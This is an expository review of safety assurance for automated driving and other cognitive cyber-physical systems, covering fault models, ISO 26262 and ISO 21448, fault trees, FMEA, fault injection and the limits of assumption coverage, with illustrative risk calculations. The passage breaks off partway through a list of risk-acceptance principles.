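# The limits of fault models in assuring the safety of cognitive cyber-physical systems

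## Faults, functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

In safety assurance, engineers try to show that a machine is acceptably safe before people depend on it. No machine is free of risk, which engineers define as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that the residual risk is tolerable. For decades, such arguments have relied mainly on a list of component failures. Engineers identify how each part can fail, work out how each failure would affect the whole machine, and add safeguards until they have blocked the paths from failure to harm.

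The method fits a machine whose makers can fully describe its job and surroundings. There is dispute over whether it also fits a machine that must interpret a busy street, and much of it has been about automated driving.

### A car that brakes by itself

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and controls a physical process, such as the operation of a car, surgical robot or power grid. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, call such a system cognitive when it reaches higher levels of automation through perception, reasoning, learning or adaptation. Automatic emergency braking is a small, familiar example. The car monitors the road and brakes if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent and the driver has not reacted.

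*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes this as a loop of sensing, planning and acting. The sensing stage turns raw signals from cameras and other sensors into a model of the surroundings, with a position, an outline and a direction of motion for each car, cyclist or pedestrian. A neural network trained on example images often does this. The planning stage, usually more conventional software, uses this model of the surroundings to decide whether the car must brake. The acting stage applies the brakes and overrides the driver. The loop then runs again on the changed situation.

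Nobody can check the decision as it is made, because the manoeuvre has to begin faster than a human can react. Nor can the designers make the car brake at every doubt, since a needless emergency stop on a motorway can kill. Rueß and Burton write the safety requirement as EB(S) ⊆ S, where S is the safety envelope, the set of situations that engineers know to be safe, and EB is the braking manoeuvre. This means that braking which starts inside the envelope must never take the car out of it. The requirement therefore depends on S, and Rueß and Burton assume that somebody can identify the safe situations.

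### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the usual vocabulary for breakdowns. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause, or supposed cause, of an error.

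Suppose a solder joint in the car's camera has cracked. The crack is a fault, and it is dormant as long as the joint still conducts. On a rough road the joint opens and the camera's memory keeps the last image, which is now an error. When the camera sends this stale image to the perception software, the camera has failed as a component. Its failure is an external fault for the perception software and causes an error in the list of objects, which is missing a pedestrian. The planner uses the wrong list, and the system as a whole fails when the car does not brake. Engineers call the path from the crack to the collision fault propagation.

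Many errors never get that far. A fresh image may overwrite the stale one, or a radar may pick up the pedestrian independently of the camera. Designers add redundancy to stop errors in this way, but they must first decide which faults to guard against. They record that decision in a fault model, which lists the ways components may fail, with failure rates where they are known.

A fault model can be wrong. Its assumption coverage is the probability that a component which fails does so in one of the ways the model lists. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of gap. A part may fail in a way the designers did not expect, such as a camera that freezes when they had planned for one that goes dark. Or several parts may fail together when the designers had assumed independent failures. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), gives an example of the second kind. A system compares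 two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If a single cause shifts both readings in the same direction, they stay close together and the comparison does not detect the error.

### Three ways to hit a pedestrian

If a car's camera breaks, no usable image reaches the software, and the car drives on. This is a simple example of the chain of fault, error and failure. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems, whether these come from random hardware failures or from systematic ones such as software bugs.

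A car with a sound camera can still miss a pedestrian when the sun is low behind them. The camera performs as specified, but glare washes out the figure and the network detects nobody. A list of breakages will not contain the cause, because nothing has broken. The companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that come from functional insufficiencies, including those that reasonably foreseeable misuse brings out. In this example, the weakness in the camera and network is a functional insufficiency. The low sun is a triggering condition, meaning a condition of the scenario that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour.

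Functional insufficiencies are of two kinds. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the equipment can do, such as the one exposed by glare. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the description of the task. ISO (2022) gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process because the specification omits it. ISO also gives an example of a false detection, in which an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard unnecessarily.

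Designers who know about a triggering condition can improve the system or shrink its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for, such as road types, speeds and weather. If they cannot fix a problem with glare, for example, they might exclude driving into a low sun. Both remedies require someone to have noticed the problem, and ISO acknowledges that an insufficiency can be unknown at any point in a system's life.

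A functional insufficiency is arguably just a fault under a new name. ISO accepts that a reader might treat these insufficiencies as systematic faults, though the measures against them differ, and ISO 26262 assumes that the function would be safe if it worked as intended. In the older taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues, a service that complies with its specification can still fail if the specification described the system's function badly. They add, however, that people may recognise such a failure only after it has happened, for instance by its consequences. The word "fault" can therefore include the low sun, but this does not help anyone who has to write the list beforehand. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, prefer to keep the terms apart and treat performance limitations as a threat separate from the chain of fault, error and failure.

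In the remaining case, every part meets its specification and the light is good. The designers wrote the software to withhold automatic braking while the driver is steering or pressing the accelerator, reasonably assuming that such a driver is in control. This driver has seen the pedestrian but is steering gently round a bend and waiting for the automatic braking, so neither the driver nor the software brakes. Burton and McDermid call this a systemic failure, meaning a failure of the whole system that arises from interactions among its components or between the system and its environment. In their similar example, a driver and an automated system make conflicting decisions because each has incomplete information about the situation or because their information does not match.

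The border between this case and the previous one is less clear than the definitions suggest. Burton and McDermid, who cite the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448, describe the standard as limited to technical performance. The 2022 text also covers confusion over whether a function is switched on, badly designed displays and controls, and clashes between functions, such as a parking brake that engages during automated driving. A good analyst working to ISO 21448 might therefore find the bend. Burton and McDermid's term is still broader than the standard, because it includes failures of management and regulation, such as a poor decision to let a system onto the road. The border may move again, since ISO lists the standard as due for revision, and ISO 26262 has had the same status since July 2024.

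### The foreseen and the unforeseen

Once engineers know about the low sun, they can make the car more robust by testing for it and adding a radar that glare does not affect. Robustness, in Burton and McDermid's usage, is the ability to cope with foreseen events, while resilience is the ability to stay safe in unforeseen events, including unforeseeable ones. Resilience is hard to illustrate because any event an engineer can describe in advance is a foreseen one.

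The meaning of "robust" varies across the literature. Avižienis and colleagues use it narrowly, to mean dependable despite faults from outside the system. Machine-learning researchers mostly mean that a small change in the input, such as a few altered pixels, does not produce a large change in the output. A network could be robust in that sense and still miss every pedestrian who has the sun behind them.

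Behind the distinction between foreseen and unforeseen lies a distinction between kinds of uncertainty. Burton and McDermid take uncertainty to be any departure from completely deterministic knowledge of a system, an ideal that no engineer reaches. They then separate it by what one can say about it:

- Statistical uncertainty has numbers. Tests show, for example, that the network misses a certain share of pedestrians in heavy rain.
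- Scenario uncertainty has descriptions but no numbers. Anyone can picture low sun, a wet road and a pedestrian in a pale coat stepping out from behind a van, but no statistics say how often this happens.
- Ontological uncertainty has neither. It is complete ignorance, in a model, of something relevant to the system, and it is the source of the "unknown unknowns".

Gansch and Adee, who work at Bosch, explain the last of these with a universe of two planets. An astronomer can predict the orbits from Newton's laws, or can watch for a long time and estimate the probability of finding each planet in a given place. The first model will be slightly off if the planets are lumpy, because it treats them as point masses, and the second will be slightly off if the observations are few. The astronomer knows about these gaps and can narrow them with better data. But suppose there is a third planet that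 nobody has seen. Every observation supports the two-planet picture until the orbits go wrong. Adjusting the old numbers will not repair either model then, so the astronomer has to build a new one that includes the third planet.

Gansch and Adee treat surprise as the mark of ontological uncertainty. They suggest that it could be measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the system's behaviour remains unpredictable to someone who has the model. They admit that the boundary between ontological uncertainty and ordinary inaccuracy is blurred. If neither a car's models nor its designers' tests contain the relevant fact, the car has no basis for detecting that the fact is missing. Burton and McDermid conclude that resolving this sort of uncertainty requires measures from outside the system.

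It also helps to distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. Specification uncertainty is doubt about what safe behaviour is, such as how hard a car should brake for a pedestrian when a lorry is close behind. Technical uncertainty is doubt about how the equipment will perform. Assurance uncertainty is doubt about whether the safety argument has strong enough evidence and complete reasoning, and whether it will still hold after the roads or the software change.

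### Complexity and the semantic gap

Burton and McDermid trace much of this uncertainty to complexity. They call a system complex if its interacting parts produce behaviour that one would not predict from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone, so having many parts is not enough. McDermid, Garnett and colleagues had already defined complexity this way in *An Initial Framework Assessing the Safety of Complex Systems* (2021), and they thought the problem worst where independently conceived systems come to depend on each other without anyone having planned it. For example, Rueß and Burton observe that in heavy traffic, human drivers and automated cars from several makers, each following different norms, can form a temporary system over which no single maker has much control. A small change may also tip such a system abruptly from one pattern of behaviour into another.

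Complexity makes it hard to write down what a system should do. This leads to the semantic gap, the difference between a system's intended behaviour and its specified behaviour. For example, people intend a car not to run anyone over, but the specification has to put this in terms that software can apply. It might require the car to brake for any object within a given distance of its path that the network classifies as a pedestrian with a given confidence. That requirement might not cover a person kneeling to change a tyre, even though people intend the car to avoid them. The gap widens as machines take over decisions from people, because a human driver fills in much that nobody wrote down.

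The survey *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) connects the semantic gap with incidents on American roads, where automated vehicles have got stuck in fresh concrete, hit a pedestrian in a complicated situation and failed to make way for emergency vehicles. It defines the gap slightly differently, as the difference between the functions people think a system has and those it actually has. Developers usually close each gap they find by adding a function or an operating mode for it. According to the survey, every such special solution makes the system more complex and less flexible in the many rare situations it has yet to encounter.

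*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) traces these problems to the open context, a world in which developers cannot foresee every situation. The paper responds to the safety researcher Koopman, who has said that machine learning breaks the standard development process, drawn as a V with requirements down one side and the matching tests up the other. It argues that machine learning is not the only thing that breaks the V. This seems right for the braking car. Hand-written rules for recognising pedestrians would be easier to inspect than a neural network, but developers would still have had to think of the person with the tyre.

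### The question and four answers

ISO 21448 asks designers to discover triggering conditions step by step, to deal with each one, and to argue that those still unknown are rare enough. Burton and McDermid reply that in complex cognitive systems some unknown triggering conditions will inevitably remain, and that the ones made up of intricate combinations of environment and system state are difficult or impossible to predict. Robustness against a known model of the system and known triggering conditions, they write, "may therefore not be sufficient". The "may" leaves the question open, and safety engineers have answered it in four ways:

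1. Some hold that component fault models, with analyses such as fault trees and with redundancy behind them, remain the right foundation for assuring these machines.
2. Others would extend the model to functional insufficiencies, and search for unknown triggering conditions until the risk from those that remain is acceptably low.
3. A school that follows the systems-safety researcher Nancy Leveson treats accidents as failures of control, and so analyses interactions among components, people and organisations instead of component faults.
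4. Burton and McDermid, among others, want designers to add resilience, for instance with a managing system, a part that watches the part doing the main task and changes or restricts it when risk rises.

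## The case for component fault models

Engineers use component fault models because a machine has a finite number of parts, and people who know a part well can usually say how it breaks. Dobi, Gleirscher and colleagues (2015) argue in *Model-based Hazard and Impact Analysis* that physical parts wear out and suffer stress in complicated ways, some of them unforeseen, but engineers can still list the classes of fault and model each one. Engineers can then reason, mostly by logic, from a broken part to its effects on the machine, or from a hazard back to the parts that could cause it.

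### From the part to the hazard

Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, runs forwards. Engineers take one component, write down each way it can fail, and trace what that failure does to the next component and then to the whole machine. They usually also record the safeguard against it. Suppose the car with automatic emergency braking has a camera and a radar, either of which can detect a pedestrian, and that both feed one shared computer. A few illustrative rows of its FMEA might look like this:

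| Part and failure mode | Effect on the next component | Effect on the car | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera repeats its last image | Camera software misses a new pedestrian | None while the radar works | Check the time stamp on each image |
| Camera goes dark | Camera software detects nothing | None while the radar works | Warn the driver |
| Radar reports an object that is not there | Computer sees an obstacle | Needless hard braking | Wait for several matching radar scans |
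| Computer stops | Brakes receive no command | No automatic braking | None in this design |

Filling in such a table reveals trade-offs while the design is still easy to change. For example, braking only when the camera also detects an object could stop the car from reacting to the radar's ghost objects, but a frozen camera could then by itself prevent the car from braking for a real pedestrian. The fault in the first row would become much more serious.

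Dobi and colleagues worked from real tables of this kind, which ITK Engineering had prepared for truck drive trains. One hazard was a truck that starts moving by itself. The listed causes were a generator fault while a gear is engaged, or a clutch fault while a gear is engaged and the engine or starter is running. Another table combined the hazards with driving situations, including a car wash and a parking space on a slope, and gave the likely harm, such as injury to people near the vehicle. The method therefore takes account of a machine's surroundings, although each line of reasoning still begins with a faulty component.

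### From the hazard to the part

FMEA usually considers failures one at a time, so it is poor at finding harmful combinations. Fault tree analysis addresses these combinations by working backwards from a hazard. Engineers put the hazard at the top of a diagram and identify its possible direct causes, then do the same for each cause until they reach failures of single parts. An AND gate shows that all the events below it must happen to cause the event above, while an OR gate shows that one is enough.

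In the braking car, the event at the top is that the car cannot brake automatically for a pedestrian. The camera and the radar must both fail for the car to miss the pedestrian, so an AND gate joins them. The computer's failure is sufficient alone, so an OR gate joins it to that pair:

braking lost = (camera fails AND radar fails) OR computer fails

A cut set is any combination of failures that produces the top event. It is minimal if no smaller part of it would do so. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {camera, radar} and {computer}. The combination {camera, computer} also disables the braking, but it is not minimal because the computer's failure is enough on its own.

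Engineers can now put in numbers. These are illustrative. Suppose that in any hour of driving the camera fails dangerously with a probability of 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000, the radar does the same, and the computer fails with a probability of 10⁻⁸. If the two sensors fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. The chance of losing the braking is then

10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁸ = 1.01 × 10⁻⁸ per hour,

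or about once in 100 million hours. (Adding the two terms counts some hours twice, but the overlap is far too small to matter.)

Designers can use this result to decide where to spend money. The computer accounts for 99% of the risk, so sensors ten times as reliable would reduce the total risk by only about 1%, while a second, independent computer would reduce it about a hundredfold. The computer is a single point of failure, a part whose loss is enough to cause the hazard. In a fault tree, such a part appears as a minimal cut set with one member.

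The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. If 1 camera failure in 1,000 comes from a damaged power supply that also disables the radar, that adds another 10⁻⁸ and doubles the risk, although each sensor is as reliable as before. (A triggering condition that defeats both sensors could have the same effect with nothing broken.) Fault trees can include a common cause like this if someone has identified it.

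### Handing the tracing to software

A car has thousands of parts, and its design changes every week. Sharvia, Kabir and colleagues point out in *Model-based Dependability Analysis* that engineers traditionally drew fault trees and filled in FMEA tables by hand, from informal descriptions that soon fell out of date. Their review covers two decades of tools that attach the analysis to the design model, so that engineers can repeat it after each change.

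One family of tools builds the fault tree out of small pieces. Its best-known member is HiP-HOPS, short for Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies, which Papadopoulos and McDermid introduced in 1999. Sharvia and Papadopoulos, in *Integrating Model Checking with HiP-HOPS in Model-Based Safety Analysis*, describe its three phases:

1. Engineers annotate each component with its failure logic, which relates bad outputs to bad inputs and internal malfunctions. For the braking computer they might write that the brake command goes missing if the computer stops, or if the pedestrian is missing from both the camera's signal and the radar's.
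2. The tool follows the connections in the design from the system's outputs back to the individual parts, and joins the annotations into a network of fault trees.
3. It reduces the trees to minimal cut sets and produces an FMEA table, which covers what each failure does alone and in combination with others.

Engineers can keep an annotated component in a library and reuse it in the next car. They can also record which processor runs which software, so that the tool accounts for the loss of several functions when a processor breaks.

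The other family works from a model of behaviour. In AltaRica, a language for such models, each component has internal states, events that change those states, and variables that link it to its neighbours. Sharvia and colleagues give a small example of a block that produces output only while it has an input, an activating signal and a healthy internal state. An event called "failure" ends the healthy state. The engineer does not have to specify the downstream effects, because they follow from the behaviour of the other blocks. Tools can generate fault trees from the model or pass it to a model checker, a program that explores every state the modelled system can reach and tests whether a safety property always holds. If the property fails, the program prints a sequence of steps that leads to the violation.

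Habermaier, Knapp and colleagues (2016), in *Fault-aware modeling and specification for efficient formal safety analysis*, show how a component fault model can be used to find the smallest sets of faults that can cause a hazard. In their example, a pump fills a tank with fluid under pressure, and a sensor signals the controller when the tank is full. If the sensor fails to do so, a timer triggers the pump's shutdown after 60 seconds. The model contains four faults: the sensor may not detect a full tank, the sensor may not detect an empty tank, the timer may not go off, and the pump may not pump. The only minimal set that can lead to a rupture is the one in which the sensor does not detect the full tank and the timer does not go off. This set is easy to spot among four faults, but a person could easily overlook a set of three in a system with fifty.

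The search takes a lot of computation. According to Habermaier and colleagues, each additional fault that can come and go may double the number of states, so twenty such faults can multiply it by about a million. They cut analysis times by up to a factor of 1,000 by considering a fault only when it can affect the system. HiP-HOPS is faster, but engineers have to write the propagation logic themselves and can get it wrong. Sharvia and Papadopoulos therefore combine the two methods. Using a brake-by-wire system as their example, they run HiP-HOPS while the design is still changing, then build a behavioural model from the resulting FMEA and check that model.

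Behavioural models also partly address the complaint that fault analysis overlooks accidents in which nothing breaks, because a model checker can look for violations in normal operation as well as with faults active. It could find the collision involving the driver who waits on a bend for automatic braking, even if nothing had failed, but only if the engineers had included the driver and the rule for withholding braking in the model.

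### Why engineers trust the analysis

Another engineer can inspect a fault tree, recalculate it, dispute a failure rate, or notice a missing branch. In an assurance case, this is a great advantage over a general statement that experts have thought hard about safety. The numbers also let designers compare two designs before building either, and the list of single points of failure is valuable even where the numbers are poor. Some rules depend directly on that list. NASA's *HR-31* requires a space system to tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophe, with the exact level determined by the safety analysis. The car in the braking example would break such a rule because it has only one computer.

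Both techniques have a long history. The US Department of Defense had published an FMEA procedure by 1980. Dobi and colleagues list safety standards that recommend hazard analysis for cars, trains and military systems, and the recommended practice for aircraft includes fault trees. Newer tools have also been tested in aviation. In *Failure Logic Modelling*, Lisagor (2010) tried the HiP-HOPS style of analysis on an aircraft's wheel brakes, fuel system, shared computers and electrical supply, and had specialists at Airbus review the work.

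This is good evidence that the methods are practical and that careful industries have kept them, but weaker evidence that they prevent accidents. Aviation also has strict maintenance, trained crews and thorough accident investigation, so we cannot tell from its safety record how much fault trees contribute. A more direct test is to compare the hazards that different techniques find in the same system, as experiments have done with FMEA, fault trees and STPA, the technique of Leveson's school.

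The record in cars also includes failures. *Holistic Data Driven Diagnosis for Dependable Automotive Systems* cites the 2004 recall of 680,000 Mercedes-Benz E-Class cars over problems with electronic brake-by-wire as an example of trouble that comes to light only after production. The paper warns that models and tests can both miss unforeseen interactions between independently designed components. The recall shows that the analysis was not enough in a system much simpler than an automated driver, but one recall does not discredit a method, particularly without a comparison to cars that went through no such analysis.

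### Breaking things on purpose

A fault tree contains predictions, for example that the car still brakes when the camera freezes. Engineers test these predictions by fault injection, deliberately introducing a fault and observing what the system does. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, used such experiments to estimate the dependability of a whole system. They combined measurements of how often the safeguards handle injected faults with separate data on how often faults occur.

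Experiments are harder to choose for driving because the effect of a fault depends on when it occurs. A corrupted camera image usually has no consequence on an empty road but may be fatal half a second before a pedestrian steps out. Most randomly injected faults are therefore harmless. In 2019 Jha and others built DriveFI, which used a Bayesian model, a probabilistic model of how one quantity influences another, to choose faults that were likely to matter. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a tool that searches industry-grade driving software for the faults with the greatest effect on safety. Another tool, AVFI, injects faults into the sensor inputs, neural networks, hardware and software of a simulated car.

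Possenti and colleagues concentrate on the sensors that look outwards: cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They sort faults by origin into five categories:

- Hardware faults include dead pixels, a worn laser or a failing radar antenna.
- Environmental faults include rain on the lens, fog, glare and radar echoes off nearby surfaces.
- Calibration faults include a sensor that vibration has knocked slightly out of line.
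- Software faults arise in the sensor's own programs, before any neural network receives the data.
- Synergistic faults arise when several of these interact.

One free toolkit has 94 routines that corrupt recorded sensor data, with 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Each routine has four levels of severity. The toolkit labels every corrupted frame with the type of fault, so researchers can check whether a diagnostic program identified the fault correctly. Earlier tools covered only one or two kinds of sensor, or treated the driving software as a whole. Most public datasets for difficult driving conditions concentrate on weather and contain few hardware faults.

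The routines imitate symptoms, which is useful because one routine can represent many causes, including some that nobody has listed. For example, a frozen image is the same to the perception software whether a solder joint has cracked or the camera's own program has crashed. Possenti and colleagues acknowledge that the category of environmental faults extends the word "fault" beyond its meaning in ISO 26262.

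So far, Possenti and colleagues have illustrated the toolkit with corrupted pictures and scans from recorded drives, which do not show how often a car would miss a pedestrian or fail to brake. Its 94 routines are also a finite list that may omit some faults. Sharvia and colleagues make the same point about fault injection in behavioural models, where the analysis is only as complete as the set of faults that engineers inject, and completeness "is difficult to guarantee".

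### Large systems, loops and software

Some criticism of these methods has come from people who helped to build them. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid, the co-inventor of HiP-HOPS, doubt that fault models are enough for cognitive systems. Burton also co-wrote the workshop paper *Dependability Challenges in the Model-Driven Engineering of Automotive Systems* (Amarnath, Munk and colleagues, 2016).

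Lisagor, who wanted to improve failure-logic modelling, concluded that existing techniques could not cope with large modern systems without modification. He extended them to handle systems that reconfigure themselves and to combine models that different teams had built separately. Even so, he reported four remaining limitations, and all of them are easy to picture in an automated car:

- *Volume of results.* A large model can produce more cut sets than anyone can read, and an important one may sit unnoticed among thousands.
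- *Circular dependencies.* What the camera sees affects how the car moves, and how the car moves affects what the camera sees. A fault tree has no natural place for such a loop.
- *Modes and reconfiguration.* After losing its camera, the car may slow down and continue on radar. From then on the radar is a single point of failure, which it was not a minute earlier.
- *Reuse.* An engineer who described the failures of a radar for motorway driving may have left out those that matter in a car park.

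Researchers have eased several of these problems. Sharvia and colleagues describe versions of the fault tree that take the order of events into account, and one technique that can analyse loops. For example, if a switch brings in a backup computer when the main one stops, it does no harm by breaking afterwards, but the backup is useless if the switch breaks first. An ordinary fault tree treats the two sequences as the same. However, all these extensions make the models bigger, which worsens one of the original problems.

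Software is a further difficulty because it does not wear out. A failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour may be a reasonable estimate for a computer's circuits, but a programming mistake is in every copy from the first day. Adding a second program from another supplier helps less than hoped, because the two may well fail on the same inputs. Even so, careful testing should find many such mistakes. In *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems*, Weiss, Gautham and colleagues (2021) report a count of 520 software faults from 18 space missions of NASA and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Of these, 61.4% appeared reliably under definite conditions, and another 36.5% had causes so complex that the failures seemed random.

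Some in the second group build up slowly. Weiss and colleagues recall the Patriot air-defence battery that failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. A small rounding error had grown over many hours of operation until the computer classified the missile's path as harmless. An analyst could have included an error that grows with running time in a fault tree, but only after thinking of it.

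### Failures outside the assumed modes

Engineers leave some of the failures they think of out of the model because they consider them too unlikely. In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, Driscoll, who works at Honeywell, warns that designers of critical systems dismiss failure modes as "not credible" even though these occur far more often than the safety requirements allow.

David Powell had shown in 1992 how much such a judgement can cost. Every failure mode that designers wrongly leave out lowers their model's assumption coverage, and with it the safety they can claim. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, sets out the general relation. Let X stand for all the designers' assumptions about failures. Then

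P(safe) = P(safe if X holds) × P(X holds) + ε,

where ε is the chance that X turns out false and the system stays safe anyway. Designers can prove at most that the system is safe if X holds. Unless they can also argue for ε, which by definition lies outside their assumptions, the proof is worth no more than the probability of X.

Redundancy makes this worse. Suppose three computers vote on whether the car should brake, and each has a 10⁻⁴ probability of failing in an hour. The designers assume that a failed computer either goes silent or sends the same wrong answer to everyone, so the two healthy computers outvote it. But suppose that in 1 failure in 1,000, the computer sends "brake" to one neighbour and "don't brake" to the other, and that this is enough to defeat the vote.

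The vote can now fail in two ways. Two computers may fail in the assumed way in the same hour, which has a probability of 3 × (10⁻⁴)² = 3 × 10⁻⁸ because there are three possible pairs. Or any one of the three may fail in the unassumed way, which has a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 3 × 10⁻⁷. The rare unassumed failure, which a designer might have dismissed as not credible, therefore contributes ten times as much risk as the kind of failure the system was designed to tolerate.

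Adding two more computers, the natural response, raises the total failure probability from 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁷. Three of the five must now fail together to win the vote, and with ten possible trios the probability of that falls to 10 × (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹¹. But any of the five computers might fail in the unassumed way, and that probability rises to 5 × 10⁻⁷. A fault tree without the unassumed mode would show a 3,000-fold improvement.

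Powell's example follows the same pattern. Each unit fails on average once in five years, and the mission lasts ten hours. If 99% of failures are clean stops, a system of two units that can survive one stop fails with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, and a system of three units that can survive two stops fails with a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁶.

Extra units help only when coverage is very high. In the voting example, five computers are better than three only if fewer than about 1 failure in 6,700 breaks the assumption. To show this by fault injection with 95% confidence, engineers would need to inject some 20,000 failures and find that none breaks the assumption. The injected failures would also have to resemble those that occur on the road, but engineers choose them based on what they already know.

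The best reply available to a defender of fault models is that designers can avoid this problem by assuming that a failed unit may do anything at all. Powell calls this the arbitrary failure model, and its coverage is complete because it excludes no kind of failure. It requires more hardware, with four units needed to survive one arbitrary failure and seven to survive two. At the same failure rate as before, a system of four computers would fail with a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁸, because there are six possible pairs that could fail. This is less than a fifth of the probability for the three-way vote. Powell describes GUARDS, a late-1990s design for spacecraft, railways and nuclear propulsion, which let users choose two units if they trusted each to check itself and stop cleanly, three if the units could authenticate their messages, or four if they wanted to assume nothing about how a unit fails.

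With the arbitrary fault model, designers do not need to foresee how a component will fail. They must still assume how many components will fail at once, and that assumption can be wrong because four cameras that face the same low sun can all miss the same pedestrian.

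## The case for adding functional insufficiencies to the model

Some engineers would handle cases like the low sun by adding to the list of causes and keeping the method. They would still trace each cause through the system to a hazard, but the causes would include weaknesses in parts that work exactly as built.

ISO 21448 sets out how to do this for cars. In its model, hazardous behaviour set off by a triggering condition leads to harm only if the scenario puts someone in danger and nobody regains control in time.

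Engineers can draw this chain much as they draw the chain from fault to failure. ISO gives the example of a car that steers itself on a motorway while a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. For harm to occur, one condition must make the car steer wrongly, the driver must be inattentive, and another condition must keep the camera from detecting the inattention. In a fault tree, these would be three events under an AND gate. ISO also distinguishes single-point from multiple-point insufficiencies, which correspond roughly to cut sets with one member and with several.

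One chain can also lead to another. *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023) describes an automated car behind a lorry with sheets of ice on its roof. The car does not recognise the ice as a load that might fall, so it follows too closely. If the ice falls, it may hit the car. The car may also swerve to avoid it, which starts a second chain in which the falling ice is the triggering condition and a poor evasive manoeuvre is the insufficiency. That chain can end in a collision with a vehicle in the next lane or, on an icy road, with oncoming traffic.

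### Searching for triggering conditions

ISO sorts the scenarios a car may meet by whether the designers know about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them. For the braking car, the four areas might look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian in daylight, for whom the car brakes in tests | Area 2: a pedestrian in front of a low sun, whom the car missed in tests |
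| Unknown | Area 4: an untested situation that the car would handle | Area 3: an untested situation in which the car would hit someone |

Designers try to move scenarios from area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to area 2 (known and hazardous) by discovering them, and from area 2 to area 1 (known and not hazardous) by dealing with them. They cannot tell whether an unknown scenario belongs to area 3 or area 4 (unknown and not hazardous) until they examine it.

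Engineers first describe the function and its operational design domain. They then list the hazards, such as braking too late or braking for no reason, and ask whether each could injure someone and whether the people involved might fail to control it. ISO 26262 grades severity, controllability and exposure (how often the relevant situation arises), and combines the grades into an integrity level. According to Putze, ISO 21448 treats severity and controllability as yes-or-no questions and leaves exposure out, without a general argument that this is enough.

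The simpler test in ISO 21448 can still catch hazards that the older one in ISO 26262 misses. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analysed a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly judges a road suitable, the driver may let go when the car still needs steering. Under ISO 26262, this hazard received no integrity level because the driver remains responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, it needed further assessment because the injuries could be severe and the driver might not regain control. The Qualcomm team then assumed, for illustration, that the risk was too high, and required several kinds of sensing to confirm the car's location. A company that examines only components with an integrity level would have skipped the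 perception software.

The next step is to look for insufficiencies, and the conditions that trigger them, in the sensors, the planning software, the brakes and the driver's likely misuse. Fault trees are still useful in this step. Abbaspour and colleagues used a similar diagram to trace the hands-off hazard back to a possible flaw in what the software had learned.

Once designers know a condition, they can change the system, restrict the function or hand control to the driver. They then test the known scenarios to see whether the changes work, and look for unknown ones through simulation and long drives on real roads. If the remaining risk meets the criterion they set earlier, they can recommend release.

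After release, the manufacturer monitors cars in the field and investigates what it finds. ISO added the clause on this phase in 2022, when it also extended the standard to all levels of driving automation. Nolte and colleagues argue that a company with a good safety culture must be able to ground its fleet if evidence shows it has seriously underestimated a risk.

### The risk from one condition

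Conditions can enter a risk calculation in much the same way as component failures. If they are rare and independent, the hourly probability of a hazard is roughly

P(hazard) ≈ Σ P(condition) × P(hazardous response given the condition),

where the sum runs over all the conditions on the list.

Suppose glare from a low sun is present in 1% of driving hours. The glare blinds the camera, and the radar sometimes loses a person who is standing beside a parked van. Suppose both sensors therefore miss a pedestrian in 1 of every 1,000 hours with glare. This one condition adds

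10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ per hour,

or about 1,000 times the 1.01 × 10⁻⁸ that the fault tree gave for broken parts. The numbers are illustrative, but they explain why a better computer would do almost nothing for this car's safety.

Designers can reduce either factor. A better sensor lowers the chance of a hazardous response, and a smaller design domain lowers the chance that the car meets the condition while the function is on. Burton and McDermid mention a target of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour, which appears in European regulation of automated driving. The glare alone causes hazardous events at a hundred times that rate. To meet the target, designers might make the sensors ten times better in glare and also exclude nine-tenths of the hours with glare.

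However, the second remedy, shrinking the design domain, can reduce failures of emergency braking without reducing the danger. If the car switches the function off in low sun, the function no longer fails there, but a driver dazzled by the sun loses the backup. The remedy works better for a car that can decline to drive in such conditions.

### Deciding how much risk to accept

Designers need a criterion to compare such figures with. Putze finds that the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 requires one for every relevant hazard, in words or in numbers, and mentions four principles for setting it:

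- Under GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces.
- A positive risk balance means that the system prevents more harm than it causes.
- Under ALARP, designers reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, which means that going further would cost far more than the benefit.
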